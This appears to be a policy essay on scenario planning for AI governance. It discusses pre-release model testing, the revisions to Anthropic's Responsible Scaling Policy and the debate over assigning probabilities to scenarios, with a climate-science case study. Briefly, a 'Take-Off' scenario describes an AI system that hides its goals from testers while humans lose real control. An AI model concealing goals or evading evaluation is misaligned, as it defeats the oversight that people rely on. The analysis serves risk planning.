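- a hedge, which prepares for its failure

Suppose Britain required AI developers to give each leading model to a government institute eight weeks before release and to fix any serious danger the institute found. This scheme would depend on at least four assumptions.

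It assumes that tests can show whether a model is dangerous. In "Take-Off", the leading system hides its goals, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. Tests have already failed in less dramatic ways. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Because of these results, the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but they don't show that the risk is high either.

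The scheme also assumes that eight weeks is long enough. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

It assumes too that developers will cooperate. In "Open Frontier", a foreign developer could publish a leading model without asking Britain.

Finally, the scheme assumes that the danger starts at release, but a model could do a lot of harm before then. In "Take-Off", the American government has the best systems for months before Britain gets limited access, and the public gets them months after that.

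| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal danger | Testers can't agree whether a model is dangerous | Pay for better tests | Require safeguards whenever tests can't rule out danger |
| Eight weeks is enough | New models arrive before studies of the old ones finish | Get access during training | Keep testing after release, with power to restrict use |
| Developers cooperate | A leading model appears without British testing | Negotiate access with other governments | Strengthen defences against untested models |
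| Danger starts at release | Companies use new models internally for longer | Extend the tests to internal models | Agree an emergency plan with developers |

The hedge for unclear tests changes the scheme considerably. As first written, the scheme let a developer release a model unless the institute found a danger, so a developer could still release a model after an inconclusive test. With the hedge, an inconclusive test means more safeguards. The government would want to decide how to treat inconclusive tests before a valuable model was waiting for approval.

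Dewar's method depends on someone noticing the assumptions. The Government Office for Science suggests looking for them by imagining three kinds of shock: a policy fails when people expected it to work, a trend stops when they expected it to continue, or something happens that nobody expected. In one of its examples, which is close to the scheme above, governments and companies agree on checks for AI systems, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in every possible use.

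### What it means to hold a commitment fixed

The health department might promise that a doctor will answer for every scan result. Suppose it is choosing between three ways to read a set of scans containing 1,000 cancers (all figures are invented):

- doctors alone find 800 and cost £10 million
- doctors checking an AI system find 900 and cost £8 million
- AI alone finds 920 and costs £2 million

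The department can rule out AI alone because it breaks the department's promise, then compare the remaining options and choose doctors with AI. Or it can weigh a doctor's responsibility as one value among several, in which case it has to decide whether that responsibility is worth 20 missed cancers and £6 million.

A filter is simple and hard to erode. A department that weighs its promise afresh every year will face a stronger case for dropping it every time AI improves. The disadvantage is that nobody has to work out what the promise costs. In "Slow Burn" the cost might be nothing, since AI alone could be worse than a doctor, while in "Take-Off" it could be thousands of lives. The department can keep the filter and still calculate the cost, so that ministers know what they are choosing. (A later section covers rules for comparing the options that remain.)

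A commitment can also be kept without achieving its purpose. In "Take-Off", people still formally approve important decisions, but they almost always accept AI recommendations that they struggle to understand. A promise that "a person will sign off every decision" holds in that world, even though nobody is in control. It would be better to commit to the purpose, for instance that a person can understand and reverse each decision, and then check whether signing off achieves it in each scenario. Otherwise, a minister who has promised to keep people in control of AI may start to plan as if they will stay in control.

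### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment keeps the same rule in every scenario, but the action it requires varies with what happens. A company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will add specified safeguards before releasing it. The company may never have to act if AI progress stalls, but it may have to act within months if progress accelerates. Such commitments are attractive when people can't agree on how likely each scenario is, because the company doesn't need to know which one will happen.

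The rule will only work if the company can tell when the condition has been met, has the ability and time to carry out the promised action, and is willing to do so at that point.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known test of the idea. When the company wrote the first version in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat programs. The policy tied levels of AI capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left most of the later ones until it knew more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It kept that pledge in the policy through version 2.2.

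Part of this worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company reports that the policy led it to develop these safeguards, and that it has added safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

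The safeguards themselves changed, even though they were called commitments. In the same month that it introduced level 3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. The reason given in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared trick for bypassing safeguards than from theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who had relied on the old standard now had less protection than they expected.

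### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the general pledge to pause.

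Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it couldn't use them to persuade other companies or governments to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had moved slowly on safety. Some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easy requirements for those levels and kept its pledge in name, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

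Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets safety goals that the company calls public but nonbinding, and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also contains new if-then commitments, whose conditions include what competitors are doing:

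- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is roughly the situation in "Take-Off". Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

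The conditions are also hard to judge. "Highly capable" refers to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Within six weeks, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which would put the company near this threshold if the estimate and the threshold measure the same thing. Anthropic would then have to decide whether it had a significant lead, and it admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

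### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. He acknowledges that people easily got the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments.

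Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff encouraged that impression. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls the change "A Matter of Trust", arguing that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. When his remark came up on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand.

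Karnofsky is probably right that the text allowed the change, but the critics are right that this doesn't settle the matter. People outside the company had to decide how much to rely on the pledge, and they reasonably listened to the people who worked there. The company also dropped the pledge just as one of its conditions was becoming difficult to rule out. That timing is consistent with an honest discovery that the policy was flawed, but it is also what one would expect if the company had found its promise too hard to keep, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

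Others made plans that assumed Anthropic would keep its commitment. A ministry that expected the company to pause before building something dangerous should have recognized that its plan depended on the pledge and that the pledge might not hold, and had another safeguard ready.

### When should a commitment bend?

Other people can plan around a firm commitment. A rival is more likely to accept a delay if it believes its competitor will delay too, and employees are more likely to raise a problem if they know the rule won't disappear before a big release. A firm commitment also helps a company resist its own temptations. Anthropic credits its policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching new models while the company was growing quickly. If it had decided case by case, the people asking for a delay would have had to win the argument every time.

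But Anthropic was right to change some of its early commitments. The first version of the policy required comprehensive tests every three months, and teams spent time repeating tests when they could have been improving them. Another rule required stronger safeguards once a model showed some ability to copy itself and operate independently. Anthropic later concluded that the level of ability it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough to need them. Keeping either rule would have taken effort without making anyone much safer.

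The pledge to pause is a harder case because it was closer to the policy's purpose. Anthropic had hoped that by the time AI reached the higher levels, governments would see the dangers and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. If that hope was a load-bearing assumption, its failure is a good reason to change the plan. There was also an older argument against relying on a partial pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a global, well-enforced pause could greatly reduce risk, but that pausing large training runs only in the West, while production of new hardware continued, would have more ambiguous effects.

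The same reasoning is weaker for a single company, and it is very convenient for one that wants to keep selling its models. Whether Anthropic was right depends largely on how much safer the world is with Anthropic at the frontier than with Anthropic paused, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that impartially.

A company can make its commitments more reliable by committing to a procedure for changing them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. By July 2026 Anthropic was on version 3.4, its ninth in less than three years, though many of the revisions were small.

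The procedure only requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so people who rely on the old one may get no warning. A six-month notice period and an outside reviewer with the power to object would help. In "Slow Burn", they would burden the company very little. In "Take-Off", six months is long enough for a sensible rule to become harmful, so the company would need an emergency exception, preferably one that requires someone else's approval.

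## Why leave scenarios unranked?

How much effort a company should put into that emergency exception depends partly on how likely "Take-Off" is. The Government Office for Science gives no estimate, and many scenario planners would say it was right not to.

Planners didn't always agree on this. In the early 1970s, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four scenarios of the American consumer market in 1980 and gave each an intuitive probability. Wack's team at Shell refused to do the same. Wilson later joined the research institute SRI International, which worked closely with Shell's planners, and dropped his probabilities. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, this circle of planners convinced most of those who came after them that probabilities don't belong in scenarios. Millett disagrees. He has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most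 of them with probabilities, at the research organisation Battelle and then at his own firm. (He therefore knows the method well and also had an interest in selling it.)

### Would people plan only for the likeliest future?

Suppose the British office had given "Augmented Growth" a 40% probability and "Take-Off" 10%. Many planners fear that departments would then prepare for the boom and neglect the disaster. That would be a mistake because a 10% chance of losing control of AI deserves a lot of preparation, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But managers might make this mistake because a scenario marked "most likely" looks like a forecast.

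The usual reply is that people rank scenarios even when the authors don't. Millett saw teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they found most interesting, which tended to match their company's culture and hopes. Probabilities made them look at likely scenarios that they disliked. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of Wack, says that managers given one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will be tempted to split the difference. An official reading the OECD's four scenarios could easily do the same by planning for the middle two. The OECD team had interviewed experts and reviewed the research, so the official would be replacing the team's judgement with a less informed one.

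Shell's experience mostly supports Millett. Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios* that his team presented six scenarios in two families in 1972. The B family, which included the future that needed three miracles, assumed that there would somehow be enough oil. The A family included a disruption in oil supply, which Wack considered the most likely outcome, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the A scenarios. For 1973 the team discarded the B family and made the disruption its baseline. It gave managers still attached to expansion two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. The team thought these were illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

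Wack ranked his scenarios in nearly every way except with numbers, because otherwise too many managers stayed with the future they were used to. His phantom scenarios also show that a scenario can be useful even if its authors call it unlikely, as long as they explain its purpose.

Some planners tell users to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. This helps users consider each one fairly, but it doesn't work as a way to assign probabilities. The British office groups its five scenarios into three trajectories. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and takes off in "Take-Off". If the five scenarios are equally likely, "Take-Off" has a 20% chance. If the three trajectories are equally likely, it has a 33% chance. The two figures differ only because the office wrote two scenarios for each of the other trajectories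 and one for this one.

Both sides of this argument rely heavily on consultants' memories of their own projects. The next section covers a more public test from climate science, and a later section covers experiments on judgement.

### Would the numbers be made up?

A colleague of Wack's remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". John Maynard Keynes made a more careful version of this objection in 1937, when he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a given copper price in twenty years.

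Keynes was right that nobody could calculate these probabilities, but people could still compare them. Nearly all of his British readers must have thought that a war with Germany was more likely than a war with the United States. They had reasons for thinking this, even though they had no set of past cases to count.

A better objection is that a single probability doesn't show how much its author knows. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2022) uses an old example in which Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match very well and expects it to be close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, though her knowledge of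 each match is completely different. Similarly, a "20%" beside the "Take-Off" scenario wouldn't show what knowledge the estimate was based on.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in, have a good answer. New information would change Miss Julie's three estimates by different amounts. If someone told her which player in the third match was the professional, her estimate of that player's chance of winning would jump from 50% to nearly 100%. One more fact about the first match would hardly change her estimate for it. She should therefore pay for information about the third match rather than the first. Scenario writers could likewise publish what would change their estimates, and by roughly how much.

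Derbyshire and colleagues prefer to measure what Keynes called evidential weight, which is the total amount of relevant evidence for and against a judgement. They would use it to choose the two axes of a scenario grid, by picking the important factors that planners know least about. This is a sensible way to choose axes, but a minister can't use it to judge whether "Take-Off" is more likely than "Slow Burn". Planners could publish both evidential weight and a probability.

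Authors who find a single number too precise can also give a range. The retraining scheme in the first section costs a third of the losses it would avert, so it pays for itself if the chance of the eight-hour capability arriving by 2030 is above one in three. If the forecasters' range is 40% to 70%, that is precise enough to justify the scheme. If the range is 20% to 50%, the ministry learns that nobody knows enough to calculate whether the scheme would pay for itself, and it might choose a smaller one that it can expand later.

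Someone who refuses to give any probability may still act as if they had one. Suppose a department spends £10 million on an emergency plan that would save £200 million in "Take-Off" and nothing otherwise (these figures are invented). If the department is trying to get the most for its money, it must think the chance is at least 5%. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage built the theory of subjective probability on this link between beliefs and choices. The link isn't perfect, because the department may be following some other rule, such as avoiding the worst outcome whatever its probability. (A later section compares such rules.)

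Forecasters can also show that they aren't inventing numbers, because others can score their forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the more favourable of the two analyses of Metaculus that Convergence Analysis cites, the site's yes-or-no forecasts about AI scored 0.207, which is only somewhat better than always saying 50%.

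Scores for short-term questions are weak evidence about a catastrophe in 2030, and the wording of a question matters too. Convergence Analysis quotes the organisers of a large survey of AI experts, who found that the answers varied a lot with the phrasing. A scenario team that asked only one version of a question could publish a number that depended largely on its wording, so it would have to ask in several ways and report the spread of answers.

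Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, argues that subjective probabilities share many of the problems of probabilities based on the frequency of past events, though even he proposes criteria for using them appropriately. The objection that subjective probabilities are made up is serious for questions that nobody can check for decades, but much weaker for a question like whether AI will match most people at most cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, because forecasters can build a track record on similar questions before then.

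### What if the outcome depends on the reader?

A forecast of AI misuse has to include a guess about what governments will do, and governments are among its readers. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a disastrous cyberattack by 2030 if Parliament does nothing, and a 10% chance if it passes a new security law. If Parliament is equally likely to do either, the overall probability is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. If a minister decides that 20% is tolerable and drops the law, the risk rises to 30% and the forecast is no longer correct.

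A scenario report could publish the 30% and the 10% separately. The minister needs both numbers, because the difference between them is what the law achieves. A hospital manager who has no say over the law needs the 20%. Convergence Analysis notes more generally that one actor may be able to change something that another has to take as given. The British office has already left out new British policies, so it could estimate how likely its trajectories are if Britain does nothing new. It would still have to guess what the United States and China will do, but a British minister mostly has to guess that as well.

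Forecasters have to word such questions carefully. Suppose Parliament will pass the law only if there has already been a serious attack. Then most futures in which the law passes are dangerous, and a forecaster might correctly say that a disaster is more likely "if the law passes", even though the law makes everyone safer. The minister wants to know what would happen if she passed it in the present circumstances, so forecasters have to include that condition in the question.

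Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, takes a deeper objection from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle thought that some decisions destroy the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can list the possible results beforehand. Derbyshire's example is the British government's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. Ministers waited about two weeks for models of the spread before ordering a strict quarantine, and the models underestimated how quickly cases were doubling. By then the government could no longer contain the outbreak with little harm. He cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives.

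The example shows that waiting for better numbers is itself a decision, and sometimes a terrible one, but it is less convincing as a case against probabilities. If ministers had used a wide range for the doubling time and asked how much harm each week of delay would do at the fast end, they would have had a strong reason to act at once. The estimate of 23,000 lives also has to come from a model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the quarantine had come earlier.

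A new AI law could set off reactions that are hard to foresee, such as developers moving abroad or keeping their best models secret. This is a reason to give wide probability ranges. But leaving scenarios unranked doesn't avoid the problem, because an official who tests the law against an unranked scenario still has to guess those reactions.

### Why a detailed story almost never comes true

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening regardless of the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%. If each of the ten steps has a 70% chance instead, the chance that all ten happen is about 3%.

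The steps in a good story are rarely independent. In "Take-Off", the arms race makes people more likely to neglect safety, and that neglect makes hidden goals more likely to go unnoticed. The probability of the whole story is the product of each step's probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has a 90% chance and each of the next nine has a 98% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 75% chance. A well-connected story can therefore be much more likely than its list of steps suggests. But scenario writers also add dates, names of laws and reactions of particular countries, and each of these details lowers the probability.

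Wack's "three-miracles" scenario used similar arithmetic. Shell's exploration staff thought there was a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces. With three independent provinces, the chance would be 0.3³, or less than 3%. Scenarios in which nothing dramatic happens also depend on many conditions all holding, though their authors seldom list them.

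Printing a probability beside the full text of "Take-Off" would be misleading. The exact story might have a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and a reader could conclude that losing control of AI was equally unlikely. Loss of control is far more likely than that because it could happen in many other ways. A probability is useful only if it refers to the broad kind of outcome that the story illustrates.

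### Which outcomes can have probabilities?

Probabilities add up to 100% only if the listed outcomes cover every case and don't overlap. The six faces of a die form such a list, which mathematicians call a partition. Shell's planners avoided probabilities partly because they thought nobody could write such a list for the distant future.

The British scenarios overlap and don't cover every possible future. The office describes them as "not mutually exclusive", expects the real future to include elements of each, and thinks the world could move from one into another. They are also only five combinations out of 15,625. Anyone who gave them probabilities that added up to 100% would be assuming that one of the five must happen exactly as described and that no other future is possible.

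Counting every possible world as part of the scenario it most resembles is a poor way to fill the gaps, because the two can still differ in important ways. For example, suppose a world scores 3 on every axis except global cooperation, where it scores 2. Adding up the differences across the six axes puts it 5 points from "Open Frontier" and 7 points from both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", so it would count as "Open Frontier". But its AI is as capable as in the other two, whereas "Open Frontier" has the lowest capability score in the set. A department that relied on the label would prepare for less capable AI than it would face.

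It is easier to start with one question and a date. The office's three trajectories are nearly a partition already, and a small change in wording would complete it. On 31 December 2030, one of these will be true:

- AI does not match most people at most cognitive tasks.
- AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but does not outperform experts at virtually all of them.
- AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

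These classes can't overlap, and a world that moves between them before the deadline counts only toward the one it ends up in. Forecasters would still have to agree on what "most" and "virtually all" mean, and the usual solution is to write down in advance how someone will decide.

The drawback is that the classes leave out jobs and security. Splitting each class by whether developers can control their systems would give six classes. Splitting those again by who has access to the systems, and then by how countries behave, would soon bring back hundreds of combinations whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Probabilities are easier to estimate for broad classes, but testing the details of a plan still requires the stories.

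Shackle thought there was a problem even with a complete list. Planners can complete any list by adding "something else", as the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick suggested in 1981, but they don't know how much probability to give it. People tend to give such catch-all categories too little. If they give it none, no evidence can raise it later, because Bayes's rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Derbyshire describes someone who believes that an urn contains only red and black balls and then draws a yellow one. She can't update her old probabilities to account for it, so she has to start again with a new list.

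This is a serious problem for a list of causes, but less so for a list of outcomes. Nobody can name every way in which AI could cause more than £10 billion of damage in a year, but a forecast of whether damage will exceed that amount covers all causes, including unforeseen ones. Forecasters can still be too confident because they haven't imagined enough causes, so they should check how often surprises have made their past forecasts wrong and widen their ranges accordingly.

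### What does "plausible" mean?

The office might reasonably call a story plausible if the broad class of scenarios behind it has a probability above some threshold, such as 5%. It can't apply that threshold to the exact story, because any story with enough detail would fail. But judging the broad class this way requires a rough estimate of its likelihood, which the office might as well publish.

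"Plausible" can also mean that the evidence supports the story well enough to take it seriously. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek and colleagues (2013) ask whether there is enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". For "Take-Off", this would mean asking whether AI can pick up unintended goals in training, whether it can hide them from testers, and whether competition has led companies to neglect safety before. A reader can check each of these without knowing the probability of the whole story. These checks test the story's mechanism, and a story can pass them and still be unlikely.

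Some researchers define plausibility as consistency with what has happened before. This would be a poor standard for AI because it would exclude the unprecedented developments that people most need scenarios for. An AI system that outperforms every expert has no precedent, but several companies are trying to build one, which is evidence that such a system is plausible.

Shackle's theory provides a third meaning. He proposed measuring how surprised someone would be if an outcome occurred, from no surprise to the surprise of seeing something they had thought impossible. Unlike probabilities, these judgements don't have to add up to a fixed total. A minister might be unsurprised by either slow or continued progress and mildly surprised by a take-off. If someone then thinks of a fourth possibility, the minister doesn't have to change her judgements of the first three. Derbyshire argues in *Potential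 Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that this supports the planners' preference for plausibility over probability. The theory fits the way people talk about scenarios, but the minister could be equally unsurprised by outcomes with a 30% and a 60% chance, and for some decisions that difference matters.

When planners ask for "plausible" scenarios, workshop participants may think of probable ones. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked participants for extreme high and low values of quantities such as future coronavirus deaths in Britain. They asked some participants for "probable" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" values. The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" values were more extreme. The experiment may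 have missed a small difference, so it doesn't prove that "probable" and "plausible" mean the same thing. But it suggests that the word "plausible" may not stretch people's imaginations, and that a team that wants extreme scenarios would do better to ask for surprising ones.

Plausibility has no agreed definition, as Urueña (2019) acknowledges in *Understanding "plausibility"*. He distinguishes between using plausibility to limit which scenarios people consider and using it to help them think about the future. The two uses can conflict. A strict standard keeps out nonsense, but applying it too early in a workshop may also keep out a strange idea that turns out to matter.

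If "plausible" means possible enough to be worth planning for, a scenario's plausibility depends on its stakes as well as its probability. A 1% chance that AI will help someone start a pandemic is worth planning for, while a 1% chance that chatbots will become slightly more annoying isn't. Two experts could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether a scenario is plausible, because one is thinking about the damage and the other about the odds. They could also agree that a scenario is plausible even though one gives it a 3% chance and the other 60%. Planners often say that teams can agree on plausible scenarios but rarely on probabilities. Sometimes that is because the word "plausible" has hidden a disagreement that would have been worth discussing.

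### Four ways to say how likely something is

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners should stop treating the two ideas as an either-or choice. There are several options between saying nothing and giving an exact number. This is how they might look for the three British trajectories, with invented figures:

| Type of judgement | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
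|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | plausible | plausible | plausible |
| Ordinal ranking | second | first | third |
| Ranges | 20–40% | 35–60% | 5–25% |
| Point probabilities | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Unranked scenarios can show a department where its plan fails, but not how much to spend on fixing it. That may be enough if one change to the plan works in all three scenarios. More often, a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others. Convergence Analysis points out that someone then has to decide which group is more likely.

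An ordinal ranking puts the trajectories in order of likelihood but doesn't show how likely each one is. If the three trajectories are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the one in third place can't have more than a one-in-three chance, because the other two are at least as likely. But the ranking in the table is consistent with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, and also with 98%, 1% and 1%. An emergency plan for a take-off could be essential in the first case and a waste of money in the second. Ordinal rankings are the riskiest of the four because readers learn which future to concentrate on but not how much probability they would be ignoring.

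Ranges fix this without implying much precision. If the emergency plan costs £10 million and would save £200 million in a take-off, it is worth having at any probability above 5%, so it is justified across the whole range in the table. A £30 million plan would need a probability above 15%, which is inside the range, and only then would the point probability of 20% be useful to the department. Even then, the department should ask how confident the forecasters are in that number before spending the money.

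Millett supports using probabilities with scenarios when the team has enough time and money and is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities, and when managers understand what the numbers can and can't do. A one-day workshop probably won't meet these conditions. A government science office that consults dozens of experts over many months could, at least for its three trajectories. It could also withhold the probabilities until departments had tested their plans against all five scenarios, so that nobody could use the numbers as an excuse to skip "Take-Off".

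## What happened when climate scientists left their scenarios unranked?

Climate scientists have published scenarios without probabilities since 2000. Many users assigned their own likelihoods, and the most extreme scenario got a reputation as the expected one.

### The scenarios of 2000

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its modellers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. They left out new climate policies, much as the British office later left out new AI policies. They declined to rank the scenarios, writing that there was "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario".

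The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought leaving the scenarios unranked was a mistake. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), published in *Nature*, he argued that people need to know how likely warming is before they can combat it. He took 3.5°C of warming by 2100 as a threshold for danger and showed that the chance of passing it depended on the likelihoods that users of the scenarios assumed.

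A simple example shows the problem. Suppose the chance of passing 3.5°C is 60% with high emissions and 10% with low emissions (these figures are invented). Three users then estimate the danger:

- One thinks high and low emissions are equally likely, and gets 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.
- One gives high emissions a one-in-five chance, and gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.
- One takes high emissions for granted, and gets 60%.

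They agree completely about how the climate works. Their answers differ by a factor of three because each had to guess about emissions.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Nature* two months later with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. This is good advice for a research programme, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, who can't build for every outcome.

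Users started guessing the scenarios' likelihoods almost at once. That same summer, one team of climate modellers treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, noting that the IPCC had given no likelihoods. As with the British AI scenarios, the result depended partly on how many scenarios the IPCC had written about each kind of future.

Grübler still opposed picking a most likely scenario five years later, when he wrote *Avoiding hazards of best-guess climate scenarios* (2006) with Brian O'Neill and Detlef van Vuuren. O'Neill and van Vuuren later led the work on the scenarios that climate modellers now use.

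### How the highest scenario became "business as usual"

The next generation of scenarios had four main representative concentration pathways (RCPs), which modellers named after the extra heating they would cause in 2100. RCP8.5, published in 2011, was the highest, at 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The paper introducing it described it as a scenario of comparatively high emissions and a business-as-usual case with low incomes, a large population and high energy demand, but didn't present it as the most likely outcome.

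A scenario like this is worth studying because a large change in the climate stands out from natural variation, whereas modellers have to run a low-emissions scenario more times to detect its effects. Governments also need to know what they would face if things went badly.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, found that RCP8.5 was widely called "business as usual" in both scientific and popular writing. The label mattered because, according to Hausfather (2019) in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts focused on that scenario. Readers who saw the label would reasonably take those studies' results as what would happen unless governments changed course.

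Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was an easy mistake to make. Researchers who want to show the benefits of climate policy need a world without it for comparison, and RCP8.5 had the highest emissions available. But "business as usual" could mean either no climate policy at all or no policy beyond what already existed. Even without climate policy, emissions could be much lower than in RCP8.5 if clean energy became cheap enough. Nobody had said which pathway was closest to where the world was heading, so there was no ranking to contradict the label.

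### The argument of 2020

In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that researchers should stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome, and that more realistic baselines would make for better policy. Critics had already complained that this worst case, RCP8.5, required a dramatic expansion of coal use. A month earlier, Hausfather had argued that continuing as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with the 3 to 5°C that people typically cited.

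Several scientists defended RCP8.5. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) pointed out that the scenario's total emissions were within 1% of actual emissions up to then. They also found that it best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and called its emissions in 2100 "still highly plausible".

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Scenarios for the whole century start from the same present and take years to separate, so a close match in 2020 is a poor guide to 2100. RCP8.5 could also be the best match without being a good one. Under the policies already in place, total emissions up to 2050 seemed likely to fall between RCP8.5, which was about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide too high, and the next-best candidate, RCP4.5, which was about 386 billion too low. When critics applied the same test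 to a newer set with more scenarios in the middle, two of those fitted much better than RCP8.5's successor.

In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think this would achieve much. He was right that changing the phrase wouldn't by itself change which scenario researchers chose. But the phrase did damage because it led readers to treat a high-end scenario as the default.

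Michael Mann worried about how people would use the criticism. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he noted that a *Wall Street Journal* article had relied heavily on Hausfather's earlier piece while dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions. The article's author had founded the institute where Hausfather worked. Calling a scenario unlikely has a real drawback, because some people will hear "impossible" and relax, but their reaction doesn't make the scenario any more likely.

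In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis for a climate risk assessment*, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), specialists in deep uncertainty, made the best case for leaving scenarios unranked. Their research included adapting to sea-level rise, which depends heavily on how quickly Antarctica loses ice. A Dutch engineer planning coastal defences could therefore be in serious trouble even if emissions are moderate, and would want to test the defences against an extreme scenario. That is a reason to include an extreme scenario, but the engineer can still use it if it is labelled "unlikely".

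### What the newest scenarios do

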